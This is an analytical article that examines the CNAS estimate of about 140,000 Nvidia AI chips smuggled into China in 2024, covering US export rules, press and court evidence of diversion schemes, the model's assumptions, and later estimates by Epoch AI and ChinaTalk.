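# The CNAS estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024

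## The two CNAS papers and the evidence they drew on

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 export-controlled AI chips into China in 2024. This is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the working paper in June 2025. Grunewald and Fist had written a first CNAS paper in October 2023, when they thought the trade was still small. Nobody has counted the chips, so they extrapolated from press reports and other public evidence of the trade, and they warn that the result is not a tally of confirmed cases.

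An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nearly all the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centres. Nvidia holds an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, and all the smuggling evidence Grunewald and Fist knew of involved its products. The chips are usually shipped inside servers, typically eight per server.

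### What the United States banned

In October 2022 the US government banned unlicensed sales to China of chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's A100 or more powerful. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a longer study published three weeks before the first CNAS paper, gives the exact test. The ban covered a chip only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a peak number of operations per second that, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to at least 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia could therefore stay in the Chinese market by slowing only the connection between chips, as it did with the A800 and H800, reduced versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100.

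The October 2023 rule closed that route by dropping the connection speed from the test. According to a US Department of Justice court filing, the controls now covered any data-centre chip with a "total processing performance" (the same product of speed and bit length, counted in trillions) of 4,800 or more. They also covered chips scoring 1,600 or more if their performance density, meaning performance relative to the area of the chip, reached 5.92. The rule took effect on November 17, 2023, and covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which it could sell there freely until the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. US officials have refused China licences for the most powerful chips by default since 2022, according to *Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS,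 a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. That policy has since shifted. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) dates the first permitted sales of Nvidia's H200 to December 2025. In 2024, the H100 and H200 were both still off limits.

Both CNAS papers use "smuggling" to mean physically moving chips across the border into China. A Chinese company that uses H100s in an Indonesian data centre over the internet gets much of the same benefit, but Grunewald and Aird exclude such cases because such use broke no rule.

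### Why nobody has a direct count

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers. The servers then go to users, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Each seller often knows only its own customer. American law gives exporters little reason to look further, because breaking the rules is a crime only if done wilfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

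BIS also has few staff to cover a large region. Grunewald and Fist count six of its export control officers in all of East, South and Southeast Asia, with one officer in Singapore responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024 the agency reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments restrict its investigations inside China, and the record of past inspections there is poor. Grunewald and Aird cite Hugo Meijer's finding that between 2005 and 2007 only 35 percent of the visits American officials requested took place within the agreed 60 days.

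Independent researchers have had more success with Russia because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian weapons and researchers could trace the chips inside them. Nobody in China has a comparable reason to hand over evidence. Grunewald and Fist conclude that the lack of detailed records does not show that large-scale smuggling isn't happening. That seems right, but the lack of records also means there is no hard figure to check their own estimate against.

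### The October 2023 forecast

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) described chip smuggling as a cottage industry. Its best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, plausibly the low thousands, would reach China in 2023. Grunewald and Aird had given the same guess a 95 percent confidence interval of 25 to 5,000 chips. The evidence at the time came from places like Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, where The Japan Times (2023) reported that two vendors offered small numbers of A100s for $20,000 each, double the usual price. Independent entrepreneurs seemed to run the trade, with no sign of a sophisticated network.

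The authors expected this to change. They thought AI would become a higher priority for the Chinese state and its companies, and that a growing world stock of controlled chips would offer more chances for diversion, the step at which chips leave their declared buyer or destination. They also pointed out that a fixed performance threshold makes the ban tighter every year, because the best chips outside China keep improving while the best chips China can legally import do not.

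The 2023 paper also estimated how many chips smugglers could obtain if they made a concerted effort. Numerical simulations gave anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands a year, and the authors' own judgement was thousands to tens of thousands. The 2025 paper restates this forecast as a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024. That is higher than the central estimate of Grunewald and Aird, who had expected a concerted effort to yield 5,500 chips in 2025. The new median of 140,000 is about eleven times 12,500. It is within the range of the 2023 simulations, but the authors had thought an outcome on this scale unlikely.

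Grunewald and Fist changed their minds after reporting in 2024. In 2023, journalists had described sales of tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s, which Chinese firms could have stockpiled before the ban. In 2024, journalists found brokers who sold hundreds or thousands at a time, mostly H100s. Grunewald and Fist date the H100's launch to after the first controls, so old stockpiles could not explain the supply. They took the reports as a sign that the concerted effort they had imagined was under way. Epoch AI interprets the reports the same way and considers the 2023 expectation of larger-scale smuggling correct.

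### Precedent and incentives

Grunewald and Fist give four arguments for their claim of large-scale smuggling, the first of which is historical. In 2022, according to customs data that Nikkei Asia analysed, traders in China shipped more than $570 million worth of American chips to Russia despite sanctions, up from $51 million in 2021. Chinese military and state-owned defence bodies had also obtained American chips despite rules against selling to them. This record is strong evidence that traders are willing to break US law and have the contacts to do it. It is little help in estimating how many AI chips were smuggled, because the Russian trade was in conventional chips, not servers costing hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

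The argument from incentives starts with the higher quality of the banned chips. The authors estimated that the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI models as the best chip that companies could legally export to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Nvidia's software was also more mature. Epoch AI had hardware data for 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

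That last figure shows a strong preference for American hardware, but much of that hardware was legal when Chinese companies bought it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models drew wide attention around the start of 2025, trained both on H800s, which it could legally import until the October 2023 rule. So the incentive to smuggle grew sharply only at the end of 2023, as the legal supply of good chips was cut off. Asked about financing, DeepSeek's founder said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

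In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips sold for a median of 1.3 times the manufacturer's suggested price, and buyers in 2024 waited weeks for delivery, not months. Compared with the doubled prices in Shenzhen in 2023, this suggests that smuggled chips had become easier to get, but a handful of quoted prices for different products is weak evidence of a trend.

### The press investigations

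The evidence comes mainly from journalism. The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times each reported large-scale smuggling in 2024, based largely on interviews with people in the trade.

The best-documented case comes from Qianer Liu's report in The Information, *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024). Liu interviewed eight smugglers as well as Nvidia employees and distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. The case went as follows:

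1. An electric appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, 2,400 chips in all, for $120 million.
2. It placed the order with a broker in Malaysia, bypassing Nvidia's authorised distributors.
3. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company, a firm with no real business of its own, and gave it a website and an email address. Nothing visible linked it to its Chinese parent.
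4. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre and housed the servers there, so that any Nvidia staff who came to inspect would find them in place.
5. Some weeks later the chips left the data centre for China.

The method gets past ordinary checks because the buyer has a local address and, on the day of an inspection, the servers are at the location listed in the paperwork. Only a second visit, or a way of tracking the chips afterwards, would have exposed the scheme.

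According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported an order of similar size, in which a trader shipped servers with more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to the mainland in April 2024 for $103 million. For the same investigation, C4ADS searched over 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese bodies that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. These records don't depend on the word of smugglers, who may exaggerate their business. Other sellers told reporters that they used several distributors at once and relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

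In early 2025, Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of lying about the final destination of servers worth $390 million. Zuhair, drawing on a Reuters report, writes in *NVIDIA's "High-End" AI Servers Worth $390 Million Apparently End Up in Malaysia* that these were Dell and Supermicro servers and that they went from Singapore to Malaysia. This is evidence of diversion, but when Grunewald and Fist wrote, it was only suspected that the servers had gone on to China.

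The appliance company's order works out at $50,000 per chip, servers included. At that price the Singapore servers would hold about 7,800 chips. Adding the two orders above and one further reported transaction of 4,800 chips gives roughly 17,000, far short of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist write that the press reports together imply "tens to hundreds of thousands" of smuggled chips, but the upper part of that range depends on what people in the trade believed. One Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. This was one buyer's informed guess, which deserves some weight but much less than a documented order.

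Nvidia told The Information that it insists on strict compliance from its customers and partners. Grunewald recalled in 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had maintained for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. The procurement records and the Malaysian case make that claim hard to defend for 2024, whatever the true volume was.

### The marketplace search

Grunewald and Fist also gathered their own data by running automated searches on three Chinese websites: Baidu Tieba, a forum that people use as an informal market, and the shopping platforms JD.com and Taobao. They searched only for Nvidia's H100 and H200, then checked each result by hand to see whether the seller claimed to offer a banned product. This left 57 listings for servers and 75 for single GPUs.

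Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had. Counted in GPUs, the average was about 1,200 for those selling servers and about 400 for those selling single cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 68,400 + 30,000 = 98,400,

which matches the total of around 100,000 H100s that the authors report for December 2024.

The calculation is fragile because it uses stock figures from only some of the sellers on one of the three sites and assumes that all the others held as much. A seller who claims a large stock may well be atypical. Some listings are probably fake or offer counterfeits, and one trader can advertise the same goods under several names. Excluding half the listings for such reasons would reduce the total to 49,200. Because delivery times ran to several weeks, some sellers may also have been advertising chips they could order but did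 not yet have.

Even an accurate total of the listings would count the chips on offer at one date, not the chips that entered China over a year. If sellers replaced their stock every two months, 100,000 chips on offer would mean sales of 600,000 a year; if the chips sat unsold, the yearly flow could be far smaller. Large buyers also probably deal directly with suppliers and never appear on a public forum, so the search misses part of the trade. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable, and treat them mainly as proof that a market exists, a purpose for which they are adequate.

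### The dispute over Singapore's revenue

In addition to their four main arguments, Grunewald and Fist point to Nvidia's accounts. Singapore made up 18 percent of the company's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, following a sharp rise shortly after the ban on the A800 and H800. They doubt that Southeast Asia could use so many chips, because founders started only 300 AI companies there between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany and 388 in Japan. They infer that a reasonable share of the chips was destined for China.

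Nvidia says that the 18 percent figure reflects where customers handle their billing, and that actual shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent of revenue. Grunewald and Fist report this reply in a note but keep the argument in their main text. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a multinational company can pay through a Singapore office for servers that go straight to a data centre in another country. The revenue share therefore cannot show how many chips the region received. Nvidia's reply doesn't rule out diversion either, since a front company could also pay in Singapore and take delivery in Malaysia. Resolving the question would require data on where the servers billed to Singapore went.

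## How the figure of 140,000 was calculated

The orders that journalists described in detail add up to roughly 17,000 chips. To estimate the whole trade, reported and unreported, Grunewald and Fist modelled the two routes they considered most likely to carry chips into China on a large scale. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the resulting number of chips and repeats this many times. The published figure of about 140,000 is the median result. They also put the code online so that readers can change the assumptions.

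### Pathway one: many small vendors

In pathway one, smugglers spread their purchases over many shell companies. Grunewald and Aird had described the method in 2023. Each shell company buys so few chips that it can pass for a start-up, a trading firm or a biotech company, and no distributor sees an unusual volume. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated the size of this route from the Chinese end:

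chips per year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per month × 12

For the number of vendors, CNAS used a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150, giving a 5 percent chance to a lower number and 5 percent to a higher one. The range is based on a July 2024 report in The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters found about 70 sellers openly advertising banned Nvidia chips and verified 25 of them. CNAS's own marketplace search found a similar number of vendors. The range allows for half as many vendors, given fake and duplicate listings, or twice as many, since big dealers may not advertise and the searches surely missed some sellers.

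This range seems reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. The number of verified sellers, 25, is below the range, but sellers that reporters couldn't confirm may still have had chips. The count is also an imperfect check because it dates from the middle of 2024, while the model treats every vendor as active all year.

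Grunewald and Fist assumed that each vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips per month. The lower bound comes from news reports they collected, which gave an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year. The upper bound is based on reports of monthly orders in the hundreds and a few single orders in the thousands.

### Pathway two: cloud companies as fronts

Pathway two relies on front companies, which buy chips while hiding who will use them. Here the fronts are working cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia. They order in bulk directly from server makers or Nvidia, keep some of the chips and send the rest to China. Local demand for AI computing gives them a plausible reason to buy. Grunewald and Aird argued that even an inspection might find nothing wrong, because the company would have a real data centre with real customers. An export enforcement expert told them that such a scheme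 could run unnoticed for years.

The calculation for this route has three inputs:

chips per year = number of fronts × chips ordered per front × share diverted

- **Fronts: 1 to 10.** Grunewald and Fist found five to ten mid-sized local cloud companies in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Adding a few Chinese providers gave about ten per country. They assumed that at most a quarter could be smuggling without attracting too much scrutiny, which makes ten across the four countries.
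- **Chips ordered: 10,000 to 100,000 a year.** Orders of around 100,000 chips by the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba made the news in 2023, and a smuggler would want to stay below that level. The appendix gives no separate reason for the lower bound.
- **Share diverted: 40 to 99 percent.** An almost empty data centre could give itself away through low power use, a lack of customers or a lack of requests for maintenance. If suppliers watch for these signs, a front has to keep about half of its chips. If nobody watches, it can divert nearly all of them.

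The four countries do not include Malaysia, although the best-documented order and the Singapore servers both passed through it, so the ceiling of ten fronts may be somewhat low. The bound on order size is a guess about how cautious smugglers are, and Grunewald and Aird's earlier guess, in 2023, was lower. They assumed about two fronts at any time, each ordering 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80 percent of them.

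The routes also rank differently in the two models. The 2023 version put small purchases through shell companies at 1,500 chips in 2025 and cloud fronts at 14,000, if Chinese actors made a concerted effort. In the 2025 version, most of the chips come through small vendors. That version uses a different method for pathway one, as well as different data. The 2023 estimate was based on 21 official Nvidia distributors in ten countries, a guess at how many shell companies each might supply, and a rate of about 100 chips a year per company. The 2025 version counts sellers in China instead, which is an improvement because the sellers can at least be observed.

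### How the two pathways were weighted

Grunewald and Fist estimated a 75 percent chance that pathway one was the only major route in 2024 and a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both. They reserved the remaining 5 percent or so for the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which they modeled as noise spread over many possible outcomes. They assigned no separate probability to pathway two operating alone.

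The CNAS report favours pathway one because nearly all the press coverage concerned it. This is weak evidence about which route carried more chips. Vendors have to advertise for customers, so reporters can find them, while a cloud company that diverts chips has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Grunewald and Fist may also have counted some chips twice, if they simply added the two pathways in the runs where both operate. Pathway one counts chips when vendors sell them in China, and pathway two counts them when cloud companies divert them elsewhere. A diverted chip may well end up with one of the same vendors. Epoch AI points out that every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, so it treats the diversion and resale figures as separate estimates of one total.

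### Reconstructing the result by hand

The following calculation is a reconstruction, not the authors' own working. It assumes that both inputs of pathway one follow lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This is a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative and may be wrong by a large factor in either direction. The midpoint of such a range is the square root of its two ends multiplied together. Monthly sales of 17 to 1,000 chips are 204 to 12,000 a year, so:

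- vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75
- chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- total: 75 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

The spread depends on how much probability the sales range is meant to cover, which the appendix does not state. Epoch AI, which reused the range, reads it as a 95 percent interval. On that reading, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.42 for vendors and 1.04 for sales. The variances, 0.17 and 1.08, add up to 1.25, so the combined standard deviation is 1.12 and the 90 percent interval runs from about 19,000 to 745,000 chips.

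This is close to the published result, which Epoch AI gives as a median of 136,000 and a 90 percent interval of 17,000 to 772,000. Treating the sales range as a 90 percent interval would give a range of 14,000 to just over a million, which matches the published interval less closely.

Pathway two accounts for most of the remaining gap between 118,000 and 140,000. Its midpoint values are about three front companies and 32,000 chips ordered by each. If the companies divert 80 percent of those chips, the total is around 80,000. When both pathways operate, the median is about 240,000, more than the sum of the two midpoints, because both distributions have long upper tails. Giving this case a weight of 20 percent raises the overall median to roughly 140,000.

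The estimate depends largely on how many chips an average vendor is assumed to have sold, which accounts for about 86 percent of the spread in pathway one (1.08 out of 1.25). The weights matter much less. Splitting the 95 percent equally between "pathway one alone" and "both" would raise the median only to about 180,000.

### The weakest input: sales per vendor

Grunewald and Fist calculate an average of 200 chips a year per vendor from news reports, then convert it to 17 a month and call it the "bottom end of reporting". The figure cannot comfortably be both the average and the bottom end. At 200 chips each, 70 vendors would sell 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the published median. Because Grunewald and Fist use the average as the floor of their range, their midpoint is nearly eight times that average. If the range is a 95 percent interval, they also allow only a 2.5 percent chance that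 the average vendor sold less than the press reports suggest.

CNAS had two reasons for going higher. Journalists had reported single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, far above the average of 200, and larger, more professional operations may have escaped notice. The reported orders justify only a small part of the increase. They total 9,200 chips, or about 130 for each of 70 vendors. Even if the average left them out entirely, including them would raise the total only to about 23,000. Reaching 118,000 would take about 40 additional, unreported orders of 2,400 chips each.

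Unreported orders on that scale are quite possible, since smugglers hide their business and the reporters spoke to only some of the sellers they found. In that case, though, the estimate depends mostly on operators nobody had seen when CNAS built the model, and multiplying a count of online sellers by a sales figure is an odd way to represent them. A separate term for large operators would have made the assumption easier to see.

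CNAS also gives a reason for a lower estimate. The press is more likely to notice big deals, so the median vendor probably sells less than press reports suggest. This is true but only partly relevant, because the total depends on the mean, which a few very large sellers can pull far above the median. The same bias does weaken the figure of 200, though, since that average also comes from press reports.

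Other reporting suggests that the average vendor sold somewhat more than 200 chips a year. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that many sellers handled dozens of chips each month. At three dozen a month, 70 vendors would sell about 30,000 chips a year. Some sellers were clearly much bigger, since another vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. The evidence about vendors alone easily supports a total in the low tens of thousands. A total above 100,000 is plausible, but it would require large operators that the reporting did not identify.

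Another problem is that the range describes how much vendors differ from one another, but in each run the authors apply one sales figure to all of them, as if every vendor in China sold 17 chips a month or every vendor sold 1,000. Epoch AI considers the resulting bounds unrealistically wide. Drawing a separate figure for each vendor makes the bounds too narrow, because high and low draws cancel out. With the inputs above, separate draws would give a median of about 200,000 and an interval of roughly 100,000 to 420,000. The evidence doesn't settle which method to use, but the choice can move the median by more than half, and correcting it would not necessarily lower the estimate.

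### How likely is a total above 100,000?

Grunewald and Fist word their confidence differently in different parts of the paper. Before presenting the model, they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. In the passage that presents the model and in the appendix, they write that the number "more likely than not" exceeded 100,000.

Only the weaker wording fits the distribution. A lognormal curve with the published median and interval has about 60 percent of its probability above 100,000, and people wouldn't normally call that strong evidence. The stronger wording refers to the press reports, listings and other arguments together, but the model is already based on these, so they can't add much confidence beyond it.

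The CNAS report also warns that it probably underestimates the difficulties of smuggling, because it concentrates on how a large operation could succeed and not on how it could fail. Its interval therefore doesn't fully cover the ways in which the estimate could be too high. This applies most clearly to pathway two, which is based on an imagined workable scheme and the number of chips it could move. Grunewald and Aird had called their earlier versions of both routes optimistic from China's point of view. The 2025 version of pathway one starts from vendors' sales in China, so it already excludes chips lost or seized on the way, but it could be too high if sellers exaggerated what they sold.

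### Smuggled chips as a share of China's new computing power

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a median of 10 percent. For inference, or running trained models, they estimated a share of 1 to 30 percent, with a median of 6 percent.

The CNAS report compares the smuggled chips with two other supplies, Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Reuters reported that a million H20s shipped in 2024. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made two to three million dies (the pieces of silicon that become chips) for Huawei. Each 910C needs two dies, and the report assumes that 75 percent of the chips survive assembly, which gives 750,000 to 1.125 million 910Cs. To this the report adds its own estimate of the 910Cs that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced.

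They then adjusted for utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve in practice. For training, they assumed 40 percent for the H100 and 910C and 60 percent for the H20. For inference, they assumed 12 percent for the H100 and 910C and 80 percent for the H20, which has very fast memory for its modest computing speed.

The medians can be reproduced approximately in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as implying that about two thirds of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly older A100s, which comes to 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.77. The table uses the middle of the range for the TSMC-made chips and leaves out SMIC's production.

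| Supply | Chips | H100-equivalents at peak speed | After utilisation, training | After utilisation, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 136,000 | 103,000 | 41,000 | 12,000 |
| H20 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 937,500 | 720,000 | 288,000 | 86,000 |
| Smuggled share | | | 10% | 6% |

Under these assumptions, an H20 does as much inference as an H100, since 80 percent of 0.15 is 0.12. It does less than a quarter as much training, so smuggled chips make up a smaller share of inference than of training. Applying the same calculation to the ends of the smuggling interval gives about 1 to 39 percent for training and 1 to 26 percent for inference, close to the published ranges. The published ranges therefore reflect almost the full uncertainty about smuggling. On the CNAS website, Grunewald and Fist present them as applying if the true number is "close to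 the median", which cannot be right. The wording in the paper itself, "within this distribution", is consistent with the calculation.

The H20 figure of a million for 2024 is credible, because it is compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate that China had bought about 1.5 million in total by April 2025. The Huawei figure is more doubtful, because it counts every chip that the dies could have yielded. ChinaTalk's later count of production since the start of 2024 is only about 650,000 910Cs, plus 600,000 of the weaker 910B. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported output of 200,000 910Bs.

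If Huawei supplied only those 200,000 chips that year, the smuggled share at the median would be about 26 percent of training capacity and 9 percent of inference capacity. Counting unassembled dies makes sense for measuring what China had secured for later use. But the paper's median of 10 percent for training is probably too low as a measure of what Chinese developers could run in 2024, provided the 140,000 figure is about right.

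## How the estimate compares with later evidence

The later evidence is a weaker test of the CNAS estimate for 2024 than it first appears. In April 2026, about ten months after the CNAS paper, two other groups published estimates of the same trade. Both were close to the CNAS figure, but they also borrow heavily from CNAS. US prosecutors announced the largest smuggling case so far in March 2026, but most of the chips in this and other new cases seem to have moved in 2025.

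### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate is an average of two calculations, one based on chips leaving their declared buyers and the other on sales inside China.

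The diversion calculation starts from twelve cases in 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone astray. Together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine tenths of that computing power comes from just two cases, those of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI then made three adjustments:

1. It gave individual cases a range for how much really reached China. For Supermicro this was $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers, and for Megaspeed anything from zero to 50,000 chips.
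2. It reduced the total for false or overstated reports, assuming that about 80 percent of what they alleged was accurate.
3. It divided the result by a detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that journalists or prosecutors have found. The 90 percent interval for this rate is 10 to 80 percent (one of the notes puts the upper end at 60), with a median of about 25 percent.

The detection rate draws on research into tax evasion, where about 25 percent of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 percent are. Epoch AI expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

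Taking the middle of each range gives a rough reconstruction, in H100-equivalents:

(106,000 from Supermicro + 55,000 from Megaspeed + 30,000 from the rest) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 611,000

The published median for this method is somewhat lower, at 530,000. Changing only the reconstruction's detection rate gives about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. The published interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection could account for nearly all of that interval's width.

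For the resale calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by their sales, as CNAS had done. It let sales vary from vendor to vendor and also rise and fall with the whole market. It allowed for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the US had cut off H20 exports to China and, according to the Financial Times, one reseller sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers reporters could in principle find, and scaled up the total to cover the rest. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

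Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each, and noted that this raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. This would be reasonable if the two methods made unrelated errors, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

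### The figures for 2024

ChinaTalk estimated that a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, used the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each chip as one H100, and ran a new simulation only for 2025. The table compares the estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
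| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 24 percent higher than CNAS's in number of chips, but 54 percent higher in H100-equivalents. The gap widens mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about 83 percent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while the CNAS model assumes about 67 percent. In both estimates, the rest are mostly A100s, each worth about 0.32 of an H100 by ChinaTalk's conversion. The average chip is therefore worth 0.88 of an H100 in Epoch AI's mix and 0.78 in the CNAS mix, which accounts for more than half of the increase from 24 to 54 percent. Epoch AI's mix seems more accurate, because the large sales that journalists described in 2024 were mostly of H100s.

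A single case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent. The median was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling in his model, and the median rose to 312,000. He warns against treating the results as certain and writes that any new data point can change them wildly.

ChinaTalk gets its interval for the two years together, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the lower ends of the yearly intervals and adding the upper ends. This makes the interval too wide, unless the errors in the two years are always equally extreme and in the same direction. It also carries the full uncertainty of the CNAS model into ChinaTalk's total.

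### How much the agreement proves

ChinaTalk uses the 2024 figure as an input, so it provides no check on it. Epoch AI's resale calculation is only a partial check because it takes its 2024 vendor numbers and its range of sales per vendor from CNAS. The sales range is the weakest part of the model. If vendors sold far fewer chips than CNAS assumed, the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates are both too high.

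That leaves the diversion calculation, which is largely separate. It includes a few of the press reports CNAS used, including those on orders for 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but these make up a small part of its total. Its median of 530,000 is reasonably close to the 452,000 that ChinaTalk got by adding its own 2025 figure to CNAS's 2024 figure. But the calculation covers both 2024 and 2025, and about three quarters of Epoch AI's combined total belongs to 2025.

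The case list can still give a rough upper limit for 2024. Epoch AI assumes that half of its 80,000 Supermicro chips and 80 percent of its 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips were B200s. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200 and, according to ChinaTalk, did not ship until the very end of 2024. Excluding the B200s leaves 40,000 Supermicro chips and 10,000 Megaspeed chips, and the other cases add about 27,000. At most about 77,000 of the chips in these allegations could therefore have reached China in 2024. The true number is surely lower, since some of the remaining chips moved in 2025 and some may never have arrived.

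This is still far more than the roughly 17,000 chips in the orders and seizures known when CNAS published. If half of the 77,000 reached China in 2024 and the true total was 140,000, the CNAS median, then journalists and prosecutors have found a little over a quarter of the trade. That is close to the detection rate Epoch AI considers most likely, so the median does not depend on an extreme assumption about how much smuggling stays hidden. It could still be wrong by a factor of two or more, because nobody has measured the detection rate.

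### The Supermicro case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Steven Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Willy Sun. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

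Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the prosecutors do not claim that every server reached China. They give a figure for deliveries only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. At Epoch AI's average of about $31,000 per chip, that is some 16,000 chips in a few weeks. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers ordered on the defendants' instructions went to China, so Epoch AI uses half of the $2.5 billion as its minimum.

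The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to fool Supermicro's compliance staff. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy was real, but it doesn't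 show how many chips arrived, or how many arrived in 2024, although the scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment.

Most of the other cases are smaller. In the Hao Global case, one of the few in which a defendant has admitted to a specific quantity, a plea deal covers chips equivalent to 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors in Singapore have now charged five people over the servers that came to light in early 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the latest person charged, a company director, faces 41 charges involving 917 servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, with several guilty pleas but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

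### The missing Megaspeed chips

The evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 may have been in storage, in transit or at another site. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

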